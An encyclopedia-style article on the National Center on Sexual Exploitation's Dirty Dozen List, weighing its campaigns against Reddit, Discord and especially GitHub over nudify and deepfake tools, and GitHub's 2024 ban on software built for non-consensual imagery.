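# AI companies and products on the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's Dirty Dozen List

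## How the Dirty Dozen List works and how it came to name AI

The Dirty Dozen List is an annual campaign by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an anti-pornography group based in Washington, DC. Since 2013, NCOSE has used the list to accuse mainstream companies, institutions and products, normally twelve a year, of enabling or profiting from sexual exploitation, and to press each of them for specific changes. Past targets include Amazon, Amnesty International and *Cosmopolitan* magazine. By 2023 the accusations included sexual images made with AI, and in 2026 NCOSE named an AI chatbot, xAI's Grok.

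Three New York clergymen founded NCOSE in 1962 as Operation Yorkville, to fight magazines and books they considered obscene. It became Morality in Media in 1968 and spent the next decades on obscenity and broadcast decency. One member's complaint about George Carlin's "seven dirty words" radio routine led to a Supreme Court ruling in 1978. In 2015 the group took its present name and shifted from arguments about faith and decency to arguments about harm. It holds that pornography, prostitution, trafficking and child abuse reinforce one another, and that pornography is a public health crisis.

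James LaRue, who directed the American Library Association's Office for Intellectual Freedom, is one of the group's sharper critics. In *False Witness*, he suggests that the press had dismissed Morality in Media for its religious bias and that the group changed its name to try to look research-based. NCOSE said the new name better described its mission of exposing the connections between all forms of exploitation.

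The health claims are the most disputed. No global health agency backs the "public health crisis" label, and LaRue accuses NCOSE of mistaking correlation for causation. He adds that sexual violence against women in the US fell steeply between the mid-1990s and 2010, while the share of Americans using the internet rose from 14 to 79 per cent, though he concedes that this is also only a correlation. NCOSE's *The Case for Naming EBSCO Information Services to the 2017 Dirty Dozen* (2017) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies from seven countries, which found that people who consume more pornography are on average more likely to commit sexual aggression. The association is real, but it doesn't show that pornography causes the aggression, and NCOSE goes on to write as if it did. Some of NCOSE's other evidence is weaker. A claim about college men rests on unpublished data from Mary Anne Layden, and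 a claim about fraternity members rests on a study that John Foubert co-wrote. Layden and Foubert were both on NCOSE's board by 2023.

Critics also accuse NCOSE of censorship. It replies that it opposes abuse and, in schools, only wants children to have safe places to learn. This answer fits the school campaigns better than it fits Reddit, which NCOSE has asked to ban all pornography until the site verifies the age and consent of the people shown. Little of the health dispute applies to the AI entries. Their evidence is mostly screenshots, test searches and press reports, and a fake nude harms the woman whose face it shows whether or not pornography is addictive.

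### One campaign from start to finish

Price (2025), a lawyer for NCOSE, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the group's work rests on the idea that systemic abuse has enablers as well as perpetrators, and that the enablers profit from it. NCOSE wants "to make it costly for them instead, so that they stop". Its campaign against EBSCO Information Services, which sells searchable collections of articles to schools and libraries, began in 2017 and lasted long enough to show how such a campaign runs from start to finish.

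NCOSE begins a campaign by choosing a target, sometimes because of a tip. In EBSCO's case, a Colorado couple had found articles with links to sexual content through their daughter's school account, complained to local officials without success and turned to advocacy groups. NCOSE then ran its own searches and reported that even innocent queries such as "7th grade biology" brought up explicit articles. It blamed EBSCO's reliance on Lexile scores, which measure only how hard a text is to read. Tactics can also influence the choice. NCOSE put Reddit back on the list in 2023 partly because groups that had signed a joint letter to Reddit urged NCOSE to do so.

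NCOSE then sends the chief executive a letter saying that the company will be on the list. The letter sets out the charges, with screenshots and outside reports, and makes numbered requests. EBSCO got its letter in February 2017. Companies sometimes get very little notice. In 2023 NCOSE wrote to Reddit and Discord six days before the public reveal, and in 2024 it gave Reddit two days. No company can rebuild its moderation in that time, so the letter is mainly a warning of publicity, although a repeat target will have seen most of the requests before.

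NCOSE then reveals the list. In 2026 it did so at an online briefing, which NCOSE's *2026 Dirty Dozen List of Mainstream Contributors to Sexual Exploitation* (2026) advertised to the press. It also publishes evidence against its targets. In a file about Reddit, NCOSE (2023) says it shares such "proof" with executives, shareholders, policymakers, police, journalists and the public, after blurring nudity and victims' faces. The campaign has also moved thousands of people to send the companies their own messages, according to NCOSE's *The 2026 Dirty Dozen List* (2026). NCOSE also put pressure on EBSCO through its customers, by offering parents a packet on checking their schools' databases. When Reddit was preparing to sell shares to the public, NCOSE appealed to potential investors.

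EBSCO executives contacted NCOSE that same February and said they were working on better filters. *Do Online Databases Filter Out Enough Inappropriate Material?* (Zubrzycki, 2017) reports that by July the company had taken some publications out of its school databases, removed links to outside sites and improved its blocking of search terms. EBSCO still disputed the charge. A spokeswoman said that the company knew of no student who had used its databases to reach pornography, that it could not reproduce NCOSE's searches, and that she believed adults had run them, often on home computers without school filters. NCOSE's executive director, Dawn Hawkins, acknowledged improvement but said the problem remained, and pointed to magazine articles about bondage.

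The ALA, which was itself on the 2017 list, objected on principle. LaRue told Zubrzycki that students have a right to receive information, even on topics some groups dislike, and that pressing for filters and suppression means imposing one family's standards on every other. LaRue also reviewed the 100 search terms students used most on EBSCO and found nothing pornographic among them. This is decent evidence about what students look for, but it does little to rebut NCOSE's charge that explicit articles turned up when students were looking for something else.

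After the reveal, NCOSE retests the product and may then declare a "victory", list the company again, or move it to a Watchlist. NCOSE (2020) describes the Watchlist as both a warning to the public and a sign that change seems to be under way. EBSCO was on the list again in 2018 and on the Watchlist in 2019 and 2020. By then, a Colorado school district had dropped EBSCO (in 2018), and Utah's education network had switched it off in the state's public schools.

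The truce ended with an NCOSE blog post in September 2020. EBSCO's lawyers called the post defamatory, demanded a retraction and complained that EBSCO couldn't check the claims because NCOSE hadn't said which database it had searched, where or on what date. NCOSE refused to retract the post, sent screenshots and announced that EBSCO would be on the 2021 list. It also rewrote parts of the post. NCOSE had originally written that a search for "city dwellers" at a Minnesota middle school brought up pictures of group sex. It changed this to say that the search brought up language about violence against women and a link to a site that carries such material. The search result it gave as evidence was an academic study of pornography use among low-income urban youth. The problem was real, since EBSCO itself removed links and publications, but NCOSE's description went beyond what its screenshots showed.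 NCOSE still listed EBSCO in 2021, although it credited the company with "significant progress", as The Christian Post reported.

In July 2023 NCOSE (2023) declared a victory over Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, when the company announced safety changes that NCOSE had requested. NCOSE was ready to move Discord to the Watchlist. Between November 2023 and March 2024, its researchers tested the changes with accounts registered to minors. NCOSE (2024) reported that explicit images arrived unblurred and that messages from unconnected adults came without the promised warnings, and it listed Discord for a fourth year. NCOSE had declared this victory before anyone had checked the product, which is a reason for caution about its advertised total of more than 100 policy victories since 2010.

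### The terms and two laws

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. A nudify tool is software that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Deepfakes and nudified photographs can both be non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual imagery of a person, real or synthetic, made or shared without their consent. NCOSE prefers the broader term "image-based sexual abuse", which it also uses for sexual blackmail and recordings of assaults. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors, including imagery made with AI. An international working group recognised it as the preferred term in 2016 (Department of Justice, 2023), and it has largely replaced "child pornography" among child-protection bodies.

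Two US laws matter throughout. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from most liability for what their users post, because it does not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish NCII, including AI-made images, and gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove an image and all known identical copies. This removal duty applies to images already online, not to the software that made them. Resemble AI (2026), a company that sells deepfake detection, reports that the Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the duty on 19 May 2026. Penalties run to $53,088 per violation, and the commission's chairman sent warning letters to 13 companies, including Reddit, Discord and Microsoft.

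### AI enters the list

NCOSE added Reddit and Discord to the list in 2021, according to Catholic News Agency. By 26 April 2023, when it wrote to the two companies about that year's list, its case against each included AI. Earlier entries may also have mentioned AI, since Reddit had already banned sexual deepfakes in 2018. The 2023 list also included GitHub, a Microsoft-owned code-sharing site, for hosting the software used to make sexual deepfakes.

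In the letter to Reddit, NCOSE (2023) said its researchers had found more than a dozen forums for making, requesting, selling or sharing sexual deepfakes and AI-generated pornography, despite Reddit's rule against faked sexual images. One user had linked to a deepfake chat group with over 58,000 members on the messaging app Telegram. NCOSE also cited "Claudia", a fictional 19-year-old woman. Two computer science students had generated pictures of her with the image model Stable Diffusion and earned about $100 from them. Unlike deepfakes, these pictures showed no real person, though buyers may have thought they did.

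The Discord letter had more about the trade in images of private individuals. NCOSE (2023) cited an NBC report on a seller who charged $65 for a five-minute deepfake of a "personal girl", meaning anyone with fewer than two million Instagram followers. It also described a bot that generated an image to match a user's sexual fantasy, and a group called Unstable Diffusion that said it had collected over 15 million explicit images from members to train its software. NCOSE pointed out that nobody could tell whether the people in those images were adults or had consented. Its main requests to both companies were still general, such as age and consent checks, but it also urged Discord to ban bots that use AI to create sexual material.

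In 2024 AI had a larger place in both letters. Reddit had revised its rules in June 2023 to cover AI-made sexual images of identifiable people. NCOSE (2024) called this a loophole and asked for a ban on all AI-generated pornography, arguing that Reddit cannot verify the age or consent of the people in the training images. The disagreement is partly about whose consent counts, since Reddit's rule protects people a viewer could recognise, while NCOSE's demand extends to everyone whose picture was used to train the model. NCOSE's own labels do not clearly separate images of identifiable people from other AI-generated pornography. Its 2023 evidence file calls Reddit's Unstable Diffusion forum a "sexual deepfake community", while its 2024 letter calls the same forum an AI-generated pornography community. The forum had grown from 48,000 to 128,000 members by then. Only the first description would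 clearly put the forum in breach of Reddit's rule.

In its Reddit letter, NCOSE cites a 2,400 per cent rise in advertising for "undressing apps" as proof of Reddit's failings. The figure comes from Graphika, a firm that studies online networks. It is weak evidence about Reddit in particular because, by NCOSE's own description, it counts links across several platforms, including X.

NCOSE's 2024 evidence on Discord included a server (a group space) called SnapDress, with over 24,000 members, where users could buy points to spend on a nudifying bot. NCOSE also noted that Discord removed another image generator's server only after the investigative outlet Bellingcat exposed it. Press coverage seems to have influenced LinkedIn too. NCOSE listed the company in 2024 for allowing promotion of undressing apps, and LinkedIn removed the material after the *Daily Mail* covered the listing, according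 to Our Rescue's *The 2024 Dirty Dozen List* (2024).

In 2025 NCOSE made Section 230 the primary target and, instead of the usual twelve companies, presented twelve survivors whose lawsuits against online platforms it believed the law had blocked. NCOSE's *2025 Dirty Dozen List Reveals 12 Survivors Prevented from Justice* (2025) summarises the cases, which are against defendants such as Omegle, Twitter, Snapchat and Grindr. None of them is about AI. NCOSE's longer explanation for supporters, *The 2025 Dirty Dozen List is Here* (2025), mentions AI only in one statistic, a 464 per cent increase in the online availability of deepfake pornography between 2022 and 2023.

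NCOSE explained the shift by comparing its work on individual companies to "whack-a-mole" and saying it was time to stop accepting incremental change. It argued that courts had misread Section 230 as a broad immunity, that platforms without liability have no incentive to become safer, and that Congress should therefore repeal the law. Yet in the press release for the same list, NCOSE credited the campaign with major policy changes at Google, TikTok, Walmart and others. Both statements could be true if the companies changed their policies and abuse grew anyway, but in that case the number of policy changes is a poor measure of the campaign's success.

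Repeal would also affect AI companies unevenly. Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, so it applies much more clearly to a forum where users post deepfakes than to a company whose own model generates the images. NCOSE resumed naming companies in 2026, and its targets included both kinds: Discord, whose enforcement NCOSE calls lax and reactive in *From Gaming Chat to Grooming Pipeline* (2026), and Grok.

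## The case against GitHub in the 2023 and 2024 lists

GitHub is the largest website for storing and sharing software code. Programmers keep each project in a repository, a folder of code and documents with a record of every change. Many repositories are open source, so anyone may read, copy and alter the code. *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (Tucker, Coogan and Pace, 2024) explains that GitHub earns its money from paid plans, not advertising. All three authors work for GitHub, and NCOSE had sent Tucker a copy of its 2024 letter. Any one repository earns the company very little, so GitHub fits poorly with NCOSE's theory that enablers profit from abuse.

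NCOSE objects mainly to software on GitHub, not to images. A nudify tool often begins as general research code for turning one kind of picture into another. Someone adapts the code to produce nudes, and that person or another builds it into an app, website or chat bot, where customers can submit photographs without seeing any code. Recorded Future (2021), a security company, describes one such bot network on Telegram, with over 100,000 members across seven channels. The network had targeted at least 104,852 women by the time researchers at Sensity, a deepfake-detection firm, finished studying it. NCOSE says the bot's source code was on GitHub. Removing the code from GitHub would not have shut down the bot, because its operators already had a copy.

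Forks make removal even harder. A fork is a copy of a repository in another user's account, and it can remain online after the original is removed. GitHub's staff cannot edit files in someone else's project, according to Tucker and colleagues, so they must generally disable the whole repository or leave the code alone. In copyright cases, they also check that a fork contains the offending material before disabling it. Anyone who has downloaded the code can upload it again under a new name.

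### DeepNude

DeepNude was a $50 nudify program that worked only on photographs of women. Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, revealed it in June 2019, and the anonymous developers withdrew it a day later. According to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*, they wrote that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high" and asked buyers not to share their copies.

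Buyers shared copies of DeepNude anyway. The Register (2019) found people trading the program on Discord and in Bitcoin forums. Programmers had fixed its bugs and removed the watermark that labelled its images as fake. Others reverse-engineered the program and posted the results on GitHub, which disabled several of these repositories in July 2019. GitHub told Joseph Cox of Motherboard that it did not proactively monitor what users posted but did investigate reports of abuse. It relied on its rule against sexually obscene content, which was an awkward basis for removing software, and had no specific rule on deepfake tools until May 2024. Thalen (2019) reported in *GitHub bans copies of ‘DeepNude’ app that undresses women in photos* that copies kept spreading elsewhere.

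Copies of DeepNude also remained on GitHub, where NCOSE found the original code in both April 2023 and February 2024. NCOSE accuses GitHub of breaking a promise to ban every DeepNude-like project. GitHub's statement to Motherboard contains no promise that broad, but GitHub was still hosting code that it had judged more than four years earlier to break its rules. The copy that NCOSE cites belongs to an account whose name suggests that its owner copied thousands of repositories to test software. If so, the owner may never have known that DeepNude was among them.

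### The charges and the evidence

NCOSE first wrote to GitHub on 28 April 2023, in a letter that focused on DeepNude, DeepFaceLab (a face-swapping program) and Unstable Diffusion (the pornography group whose members used image-generation code from GitHub). Its second letter, *GitHub on 2024 Dirty Dozen List* (2024), went to the chief executives of GitHub and Microsoft on 3 April 2024, a week before NCOSE revealed that year's list. It repeated most of the earlier charges and gave much more space to CSAM.

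NCOSE begins with nudify repositories, which it says rose by 20 per cent, from 54 in May 2023 to 68 in February 2024. The rise is 26 per cent. NCOSE probably divided the increase of 14 by the later figure instead of the earlier one, and so understated its own case. A bigger problem is that it counted search results. *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* (2024), NCOSE's campaign page, gives the same two figures as the numbers of results for "deepnude". Such a search can pick up duplicates, abandoned projects and tools for detecting fakes, and it misses any nudify tool with a different name. The count is therefore weak evidence of how many working tools GitHub hosted, or of whether the number was growing.

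The charge about DeepFaceLab rests on better evidence. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that puts one person's face on another person in a video while keeping the second person's expressions and movements. The program can put an actress's face on a pornographic performer's body, though it doesn't undress anyone. It also has many other uses. Fortune (2021) reported that a visual-effects artist used it to make the viral fake Tom Cruise videos, training it on 13,000 images of the actor. *Practical Digital Disguises* (2022) used it to hide patients' faces in video recordings.

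NCOSE complained that DeepFaceLab's GitHub page sent people to MrDeepFakes, a site devoted to deepfake pornography of celebrities. Vice's *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From ‘Deep Tom Cruise’* confirms this. In 2022 its reporter found that the page linked repeatedly to MrDeepFakes, for the program's main guide and for collections of face images, and that members of the site had helped develop the program. NCOSE's 2023 letter also said that DeepFaceLab's creator was a founder of MrDeepFakes. But the Vice article, which NCOSE cites several times, distinguishes the site's operator from DeepFaceLab's developer, known as Ivan Perov, who posted on the site's forum.

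NCOSE's best-known figure about DeepFaceLab is much weaker. In the 2023 letter NCOSE says that people used the program to make an estimated 95 per cent of all sexual deepfakes and, two pages later, about 95 per cent of all deepfake videos. It cites the paper by Petrov and colleagues, which contains no such figure, and the project's GitHub page, where the developers claimed that "more than 95 percent of deepfake videos" came from their software. Vice could not verify that claim. NCOSE's later *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* gives the figure as 95 per cent of "all deepfakes", which would include still images that DeepFaceLab had nothing to do with. DeepFaceLab was probably the leading tool for face-swapped video around 2022, since the reporter found that most makers of deepfake pornography credited it, but nobody has shown that its share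 was 95 per cent.

NCOSE's evidence on CSAM begins with Ireland, where the national hotline for illegal content recorded 5,105 reports in 2022 that contained "computer-generated" imagery. That was 37 per cent of its confirmed CSAM reports, up from 9 per cent in 2021. NCOSE then calls this imagery "AI-generated", but the hotline's category ranges from simple hand-drawn cartoons to photorealistic AI images, according to Hotline.ie's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), which doesn't state how many of the 5,105 reports involved AI. The 2021 figure also covers "computer generated or drawn content", according to Hotline.ie's *25% more child sexual abuse material removed* (2024). NCOSE took the numbers from an Irish Examiner story, *AI driving child sex abuse imagery*, whose headline also attributes the imagery to AI.

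There are other reasons to doubt that AI explains the Irish jump. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image model, became public only in August 2022. RTÉ reported that the hotline's count for the category then fell by 44 per cent in 2023, the year in which NCOSE says AI-made CSAM exploded. NCOSE may still have been right about the trend. One of the hotline's analysts was already warning that AI could turn any picture of a child into CSAM, and the category rose by 325 per cent in 2025, according to Osborne's *Computer-generated child sexual abuse material rose by 325 per cent last year*. None of these figures shows which software made the images, so they can't establish GitHub's share of the blame.

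NCOSE also says that the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,200 suspected CSAM images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, and that the dataset is "on GitHub". Its only source for this is the home page of the GitHub account belonging to LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the dataset. LAION used that account for code. The dataset is a list of billions of captioned web links to images, rather than the images themselves, and LAION distributed it through Hugging Face, not GitHub. The campaign page also confuses the dataset with the model, describing LAION-5B as "a popular generative AI platform called Stable Diffusion". The Stanford finding matters for the companies that trained models on the links, but it is not evidence that GitHub hosted CSAM.

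The letter's other CSAM target is the Stable Diffusion web interface, a very popular program for using the image model through a browser. NCOSE objects that the interface has no content filter switched on by default. It says GitHub suspended the project in late 2022 over links to add-ons that produced sexual images of people who looked like minors, then restored it once the links were removed. NCOSE could still reach the links in 2024, but the page it cites compares old versions of the project's documentation, which GitHub had kept after the developers deleted the links. NCOSE also cites a BBC investigation into the sale of AI-made CSAM and says the sellers used this interface.

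NCOSE also criticizes GitHub's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for suspected CSAM. It says GitHub was one of 36 online services for which more than 90 per cent of reports in 2022 lacked the information needed to act on them. This would be a failing, but NCOSE doesn't say how many reports GitHub sent, and nine useless reports out of ten would be a much smaller problem than 9,000 out of 10,000. The criticism also concerns illegal files that GitHub had already detected, so it has little bearing on what GitHub should do about software.

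NCOSE says it alerted a Microsoft contact in 2023, filed numerous reports about abusive repositories through GitHub's official form that November and followed up on each in December. It says it received only an automated email saying that a team was investigating. GitHub may have looked into the reports without replying. Still, this is among the most damaging charges, because GitHub had defended its lack of proactive monitoring by saying that it investigated reports of abuse.

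Finally, NCOSE accuses GitHub of exposing minors to harmful material. GitHub accepts users from the age of 13 and promotes itself to schools, and NCOSE found no parental controls or age checks. Its main example is a 15-year-old boy who had created and shared nudify code. He left GitHub after legal and psychological trouble, and his farewell post included a file that displayed explicit celebrity deepfakes. One case can't show how common this is. NCOSE also cites 1.5 million sign-ups for GitHub's student pack, but that figure includes college students.

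### The five requests

NCOSE ends the letter by asking GitHub to:

1. ban public and private repositories for making sexual deepfakes, nudify tools or AI-generated pornography, and prevent copies;
2. ban repositories for scraping (automatically collecting) pornography and other sexual images;
3. moderate projects and community forums proactively;
4. make the repositories of middle-school and high-school students private by default;
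5. add parental controls, controls for teachers and age limits on unsuitable repositories.

It had made the same five requests in 2023, except that the fourth then covered all students.

The first request goes well beyond non-consensual imagery, since it would ban software for generating pornography that shows no real person. It would also require GitHub to find out what is in private repositories. The fourth request wouldn't achieve its stated aim of shielding minors from harmful content. A private setting hides a pupil's work from strangers, but the pupil can still open other people's public projects.

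The second request responds to a real abuse. In 2023 NCOSE cited a Vice investigation of a dataset for AI pornography. The dataset included videos of women whom producers had trafficked or assaulted, and NCOSE said that people had collected the videos with scrapers from GitHub. But a ban on downloading tools would also affect many legitimate users. In 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for saving online videos, after a complaint from the record industry, then restored it after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed to its uses in archiving, accessibility and journalism.

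### What a code host should answer for

Section 230 probably shields GitHub from most lawsuits over what its users upload, so the dispute is mainly about what the company should do voluntarily. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) says that the company must address the harms of deepfake tools "while protecting valuable research". How much GitHub should do depends heavily on the tool.

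DeepNude is the easiest case for removal because it had one purpose and its own developers had disowned it. On GitHub, strangers can find a project by searching, rate it and fix one another's mistakes. Removal can't erase the code, but it takes away those advantages and makes the code harder for a curious teenager to find. GitHub's usual worry about takedowns hardly applies here. Tucker and colleagues warn that deleting one piece of code can break countless programs that depend on it, but that is true of shared components, not of a finished nudify app.

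Developers who commented on GitHub's 2024 proposal raised a better objection. One argued that banning tools is too vague, because a developer can market the same tool as something else, and that targeting the finished images would be clearer. Relabelling is a real problem, but targeting images means acting after someone has already made a fake nude. A disguised tool will also reach fewer people, so the risk of relabelling is a poor reason to keep hosting DeepNude under its own name.

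The Stable Diffusion web interface is much harder to condemn. NCOSE's best argument is that the possible harm is extreme and that a filter switched on by default would barely inconvenience ordinary users. Such a filter might stop a child or a casual user, but not a determined abuser, who can edit open-source code. Removing the interface would punish many people for what a few do with it, and those few could move to another interface for the same model. GitHub's reported response in 2022 was more proportionate, since it made the developers remove the links to the abusive add-ons and left the general software alone.

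DeepFaceLab falls between the two. Nikolay Chervoniy, one of its developers, told Vice that "how people use that tool is not our responsibility". That is a weak defence of his own conduct, though it would be a reasonable one of the code alone, because the reporter had seen chats in which he solved technical problems for people who were clearly making non-consensual pornography. The project also relied on MrDeepFakes for its instructions. GitHub could have acted on the links to that site without deciding whether face-swapping software is acceptable in general, and given the developers a chance to remove them first. That would have kept the program available to film-makers and researchers, who lost access to the main repository when GitHub took it down after the 2024 policy change.

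## What GitHub changed, and whether the list caused it

Less than six weeks after NCOSE revealed the 2024 list, GitHub banned projects made for producing NCII. NCOSE claims this as a victory. The main events of that year were:

- **3 April:** NCOSE writes to GitHub and Microsoft.
- **10 April:** NCOSE reveals the list.
- **18 April:** GitHub proposes a ban on tools for making NCII and disinformation, and invites comments until 20 May.
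- **21 May:** The ban takes effect, with its wording unchanged.
- **23 May:** The White House calls on technology companies to act against image-based sexual abuse.
- **12 September:** The White House announces voluntary commitments from AI companies and mentions GitHub's ban.
- **11 October:** NCOSE adds the ban to its campaign page. It also declares victory in a separate post.

### The rule and the objections to it

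The 2024 rule covered projects designed to make NCII or disinformation with synthetic media, and projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" such a use. The rule depends on a project's purpose and presentation, so GitHub still allows a program that could produce a fake nude unless its developers built it for that or steer users towards it.

GitHub compared this with its policy on malware. Security researchers study attack code to detect and block it, so GitHub hosts such code when people share it for research, but not when they use it in active attacks. The comparison is more useful as a defence of open research than as a guide to enforcement. Someone who downloads a nudify tool runs it on their own computer, where GitHub can't see the abuse. GitHub therefore has to judge largely by what developers write about their projects, so developers may be able to escape the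 ban just by relabelling a tool.

Many of the developers who commented thought the rule was too vague. One asked whether it would cover Stable Diffusion and the programs built around it. A GitHub employee replied in the discussion under *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools* that the rule would not affect general-purpose tools, that uncensored models would be allowed for research, and that developers could appeal removals.

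The developer had already seen that if GitHub exempted general tools such as Stable Diffusion, the rule might do little to prevent deepfakes. People often make deepfakes with Stable Diffusion by training a small add-on model on pictures of one person, then generating any image of that person they like. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) later counted almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96 per cent targeted women. Most of the models were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, so a stricter rule at GitHub would not have removed them. GitHub claimed only that its rule would make ready-made abuse tools harder for a mass audience to get.

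Another user, who had reported game-cheating programs to GitHub without success, asked why AI tools deserved special treatment. GitHub replied that it had received the feedback and was making no further changes. The user called this "a non-answer", which was partly fair because GitHub never explained the difference. It could have pointed out that a fake nude does far more harm to its victim than a cheat does to other players.

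### What happened to DeepFaceLab

DeepFaceLab, the face-swapping program whose page sent users to MrDeepFakes, soon became a public test case for the rule. On 21 May its developer, Ivan Perov, wrote in the discussion that GitHub was going to remove his repository in three days. He denied that it had any working direct links to intimate content, and warned that removals would drive researchers underground and leave nothing to train deepfake detectors on. He said he had planned to publish a new face-swapping method but would now give it only to "VIP customers".

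jessephus (2024), the GitHub employee who had posted the proposal, answered that GitHub did not want to push this research out of public view. GitHub hoped that Perov would keep the project public "with a few modifications", and could give him more time. In general, though, it would now expect projects not to link to sites that promote and distribute NCII. The next day Perov reported that GitHub's support staff had told him to remove his links to MrDeepFakes. He objected that they led only to the site's forum, and said that a witch hunt had begun.

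Users bought and sold custom non-consensual deepfakes on the site's forum, according to CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*. Perov's point about detectors was stronger, because researchers do need fakes made with the tools that abusers use. But GitHub was asking him to delete some links, which would not have hindered those researchers.

NCOSE says that GitHub then removed DeepFaceLab, and presents this as a main result of the new rule. If GitHub did so, the removal was temporary. On 29 May, after the three days had passed, Perov's GitHub profile, iperov, still listed the repository as a "public archive". Nobody can change an archived repository, but anyone can still read and copy it. According to a notice on the project page of Petrov and colleagues, the owner archived the repository on 13 November 2024. The page was still public in October 2025, but by then it no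 longer named MrDeepFakes.

The dates suggest that Perov reopened the repository after May and froze it again in November. He would have had to reopen it to delete the links. He had probably not deleted them by 12 July, when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded no changes to the files since October 2023. GitHub may then have disabled the repository until he complied, which would explain why NCOSE reported it gone in October. Alternatively, NCOSE may have mistaken a frozen repository for a deleted one. In either case, film-makers, researchers and people making pornography lost access for a few months at most.

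Even a permanent removal would have left many copies. Users had made 10,383 forks by July 2024, and the project page links to outside hosts for the Windows version.

Little is known about other removals. Tucker and colleagues write that GitHub took down some projects specifically for NCII or disinformation and let other developers edit theirs, but they give no numbers or names. In January 2025, a nursing-home worker complained in the same discussion that GitHub had disabled a face-swapping project. The worker described using one such program, Roop-Unleashed, to put a dead man's face into film scenes for his 88-year-old widow, who asked to watch them again and again. GitHub's rule doesn't forbid that use, but people can lose a project they rely on because of how its developers present it.

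### The current rule and NCOSE's five requests

GitHub has since rewritten the rule. jessephus (2025) proposed reorganising the site's policies on 16 September 2025, and GitHub adopted the proposal on 23 October. GitHub moved the rule on AI tools out of the misinformation policy and into a separate policy. The current policy bans projects that promote the use of language models or other synthetic-media tools to make NCII, CSAM or violent extremist propaganda. It no longer mentions disinformation.

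The addition of CSAM addresses one of NCOSE's main complaints from 2024, that GitHub scanned for abuse images but allowed software that could produce them. GitHub also now explains how it judges a project. It may consider how developers configure, market and document the software, which outside sites they link to and what kind of support they give users. DeepFaceLab would have been vulnerable on the last two counts, given its links to MrDeepFakes and because one of its developers helped people making non-consensual pornography. These criteria make the rule less vague than it was in 2024, although GitHub can still consider "any other relevant facts".

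Measured against NCOSE's five requests, the result is modest:

| NCOSE's request | What GitHub has done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ban repositories for sexual deepfakes, nudify tools and AI-generated pornography, and prevent copies | Bans projects made or promoted for NCII and CSAM, but has no known system for blocking copies | Partly met |
| Ban repositories for scraping pornography and other sexual images | No known change | Not met |
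| Moderate projects and forums proactively | Approached DeepFaceLab's developer itself, but still relies heavily on user reports | Mostly unmet |
| Make school students' repositories private by default | No known change | Not met |
| Add parental controls, teacher controls and age limits | No known change | Not met |

GitHub has only partly met the first request, because NCOSE wanted a ban on all software for AI-generated pornography. GitHub's separate rule on obscene content forbids pornographic images on the site, including computer-generated ones, but doesn't cover software that makes pornography of invented people. On the third request, GitHub says it may use automated tools to find CSAM, such as hash matching, which compares files with known abuse images. NCOSE itself says GitHub was already doing this before the 2024 list, so it can't count as a concession.

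### How much credit NCOSE deserves

NCOSE claims credit for the change because of its timing. It says that GitHub "began considering" the change only a week after the list came out, and that this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But on that date, 18 April, GitHub published finished wording and a blog post explaining it, so it must have begun considering the change earlier. NCOSE had sent its letter 15 days before the post, which was long enough to draft a one-sentence rule, although that would be fast for a company that had ignored the same requests for a year.

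GitHub gave other reasons for the change, citing a big year for elections, worries about deepfake videos, images and robocalls, and several prominent cases of NCII that had led to a wave of state and federal bills. It didn't mention NCOSE, but that proves nothing, because a company has little to gain from admitting that a pressure group influenced it. The rule itself is better evidence. GitHub put it in the misinformation policy and gave equal weight to disinformation, which NCOSE hadn't asked it to address. It left out tools for making CSAM, which NCOSE had put at the front of its 2024 letter. If GitHub had been writing mainly to satisfy NCOSE, it would probably have included those tools and given disinformation less weight.

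The demand that Perov remove his links to MrDeepFakes fits NCOSE's account better, since NCOSE had complained about those links in both of its letters. But Vice had also exposed the links in 2022, and anyone at GitHub could have seen them on the project's page. The list may have led GitHub to act somewhat sooner or look harder at DeepFaceLab. It was probably not the main cause, because GitHub adopted no such rule after the 2023 listing and the other pressures had grown a great deal by 2024.

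GitHub announced the change on its blog and took public comments for a month, though NCOSE says GitHub made the change "quietly". None of the commenters identified themselves as speaking for NCOSE, which says it learned of the rule only from the White House announcement in September. It therefore missed the chance to argue for a broader ban during the comment period. In an undated post written after the 2024 listing, NCOSE told supporters that GitHub had "done nothing". If it wrote this after 21 May, it was wrong. GitHub shares the blame for the confusion, because NCOSE says it repeatedly asked contacts at GitHub and Microsoft whether anything had changed and nobody mentioned the rule.

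The White House announcement doesn't settle what caused the change either. NCOSE describes it as containing a public pledge from GitHub, but the White House (2024) said only that GitHub had updated its policies. The new promises about training data and testing came from six other organisations, including GitHub's owner, Microsoft. The White House also listed the rule among steps companies had taken since its appeal in May, but that appeal, *A Call to Action to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (White House, 2024), came out two days after the rule took effect, so it can't have caused it.

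The 19th (2024) reported that the promises had no official means of enforcement. Brandie Nonnecke, a technology-policy researcher at Berkeley, told the outlet that voluntary commitments can let companies set the standards by which others judge them. GitHub's rule was binding on its users, but GitHub alone decides how strictly to apply it.

### Deepfake abuse since the rule

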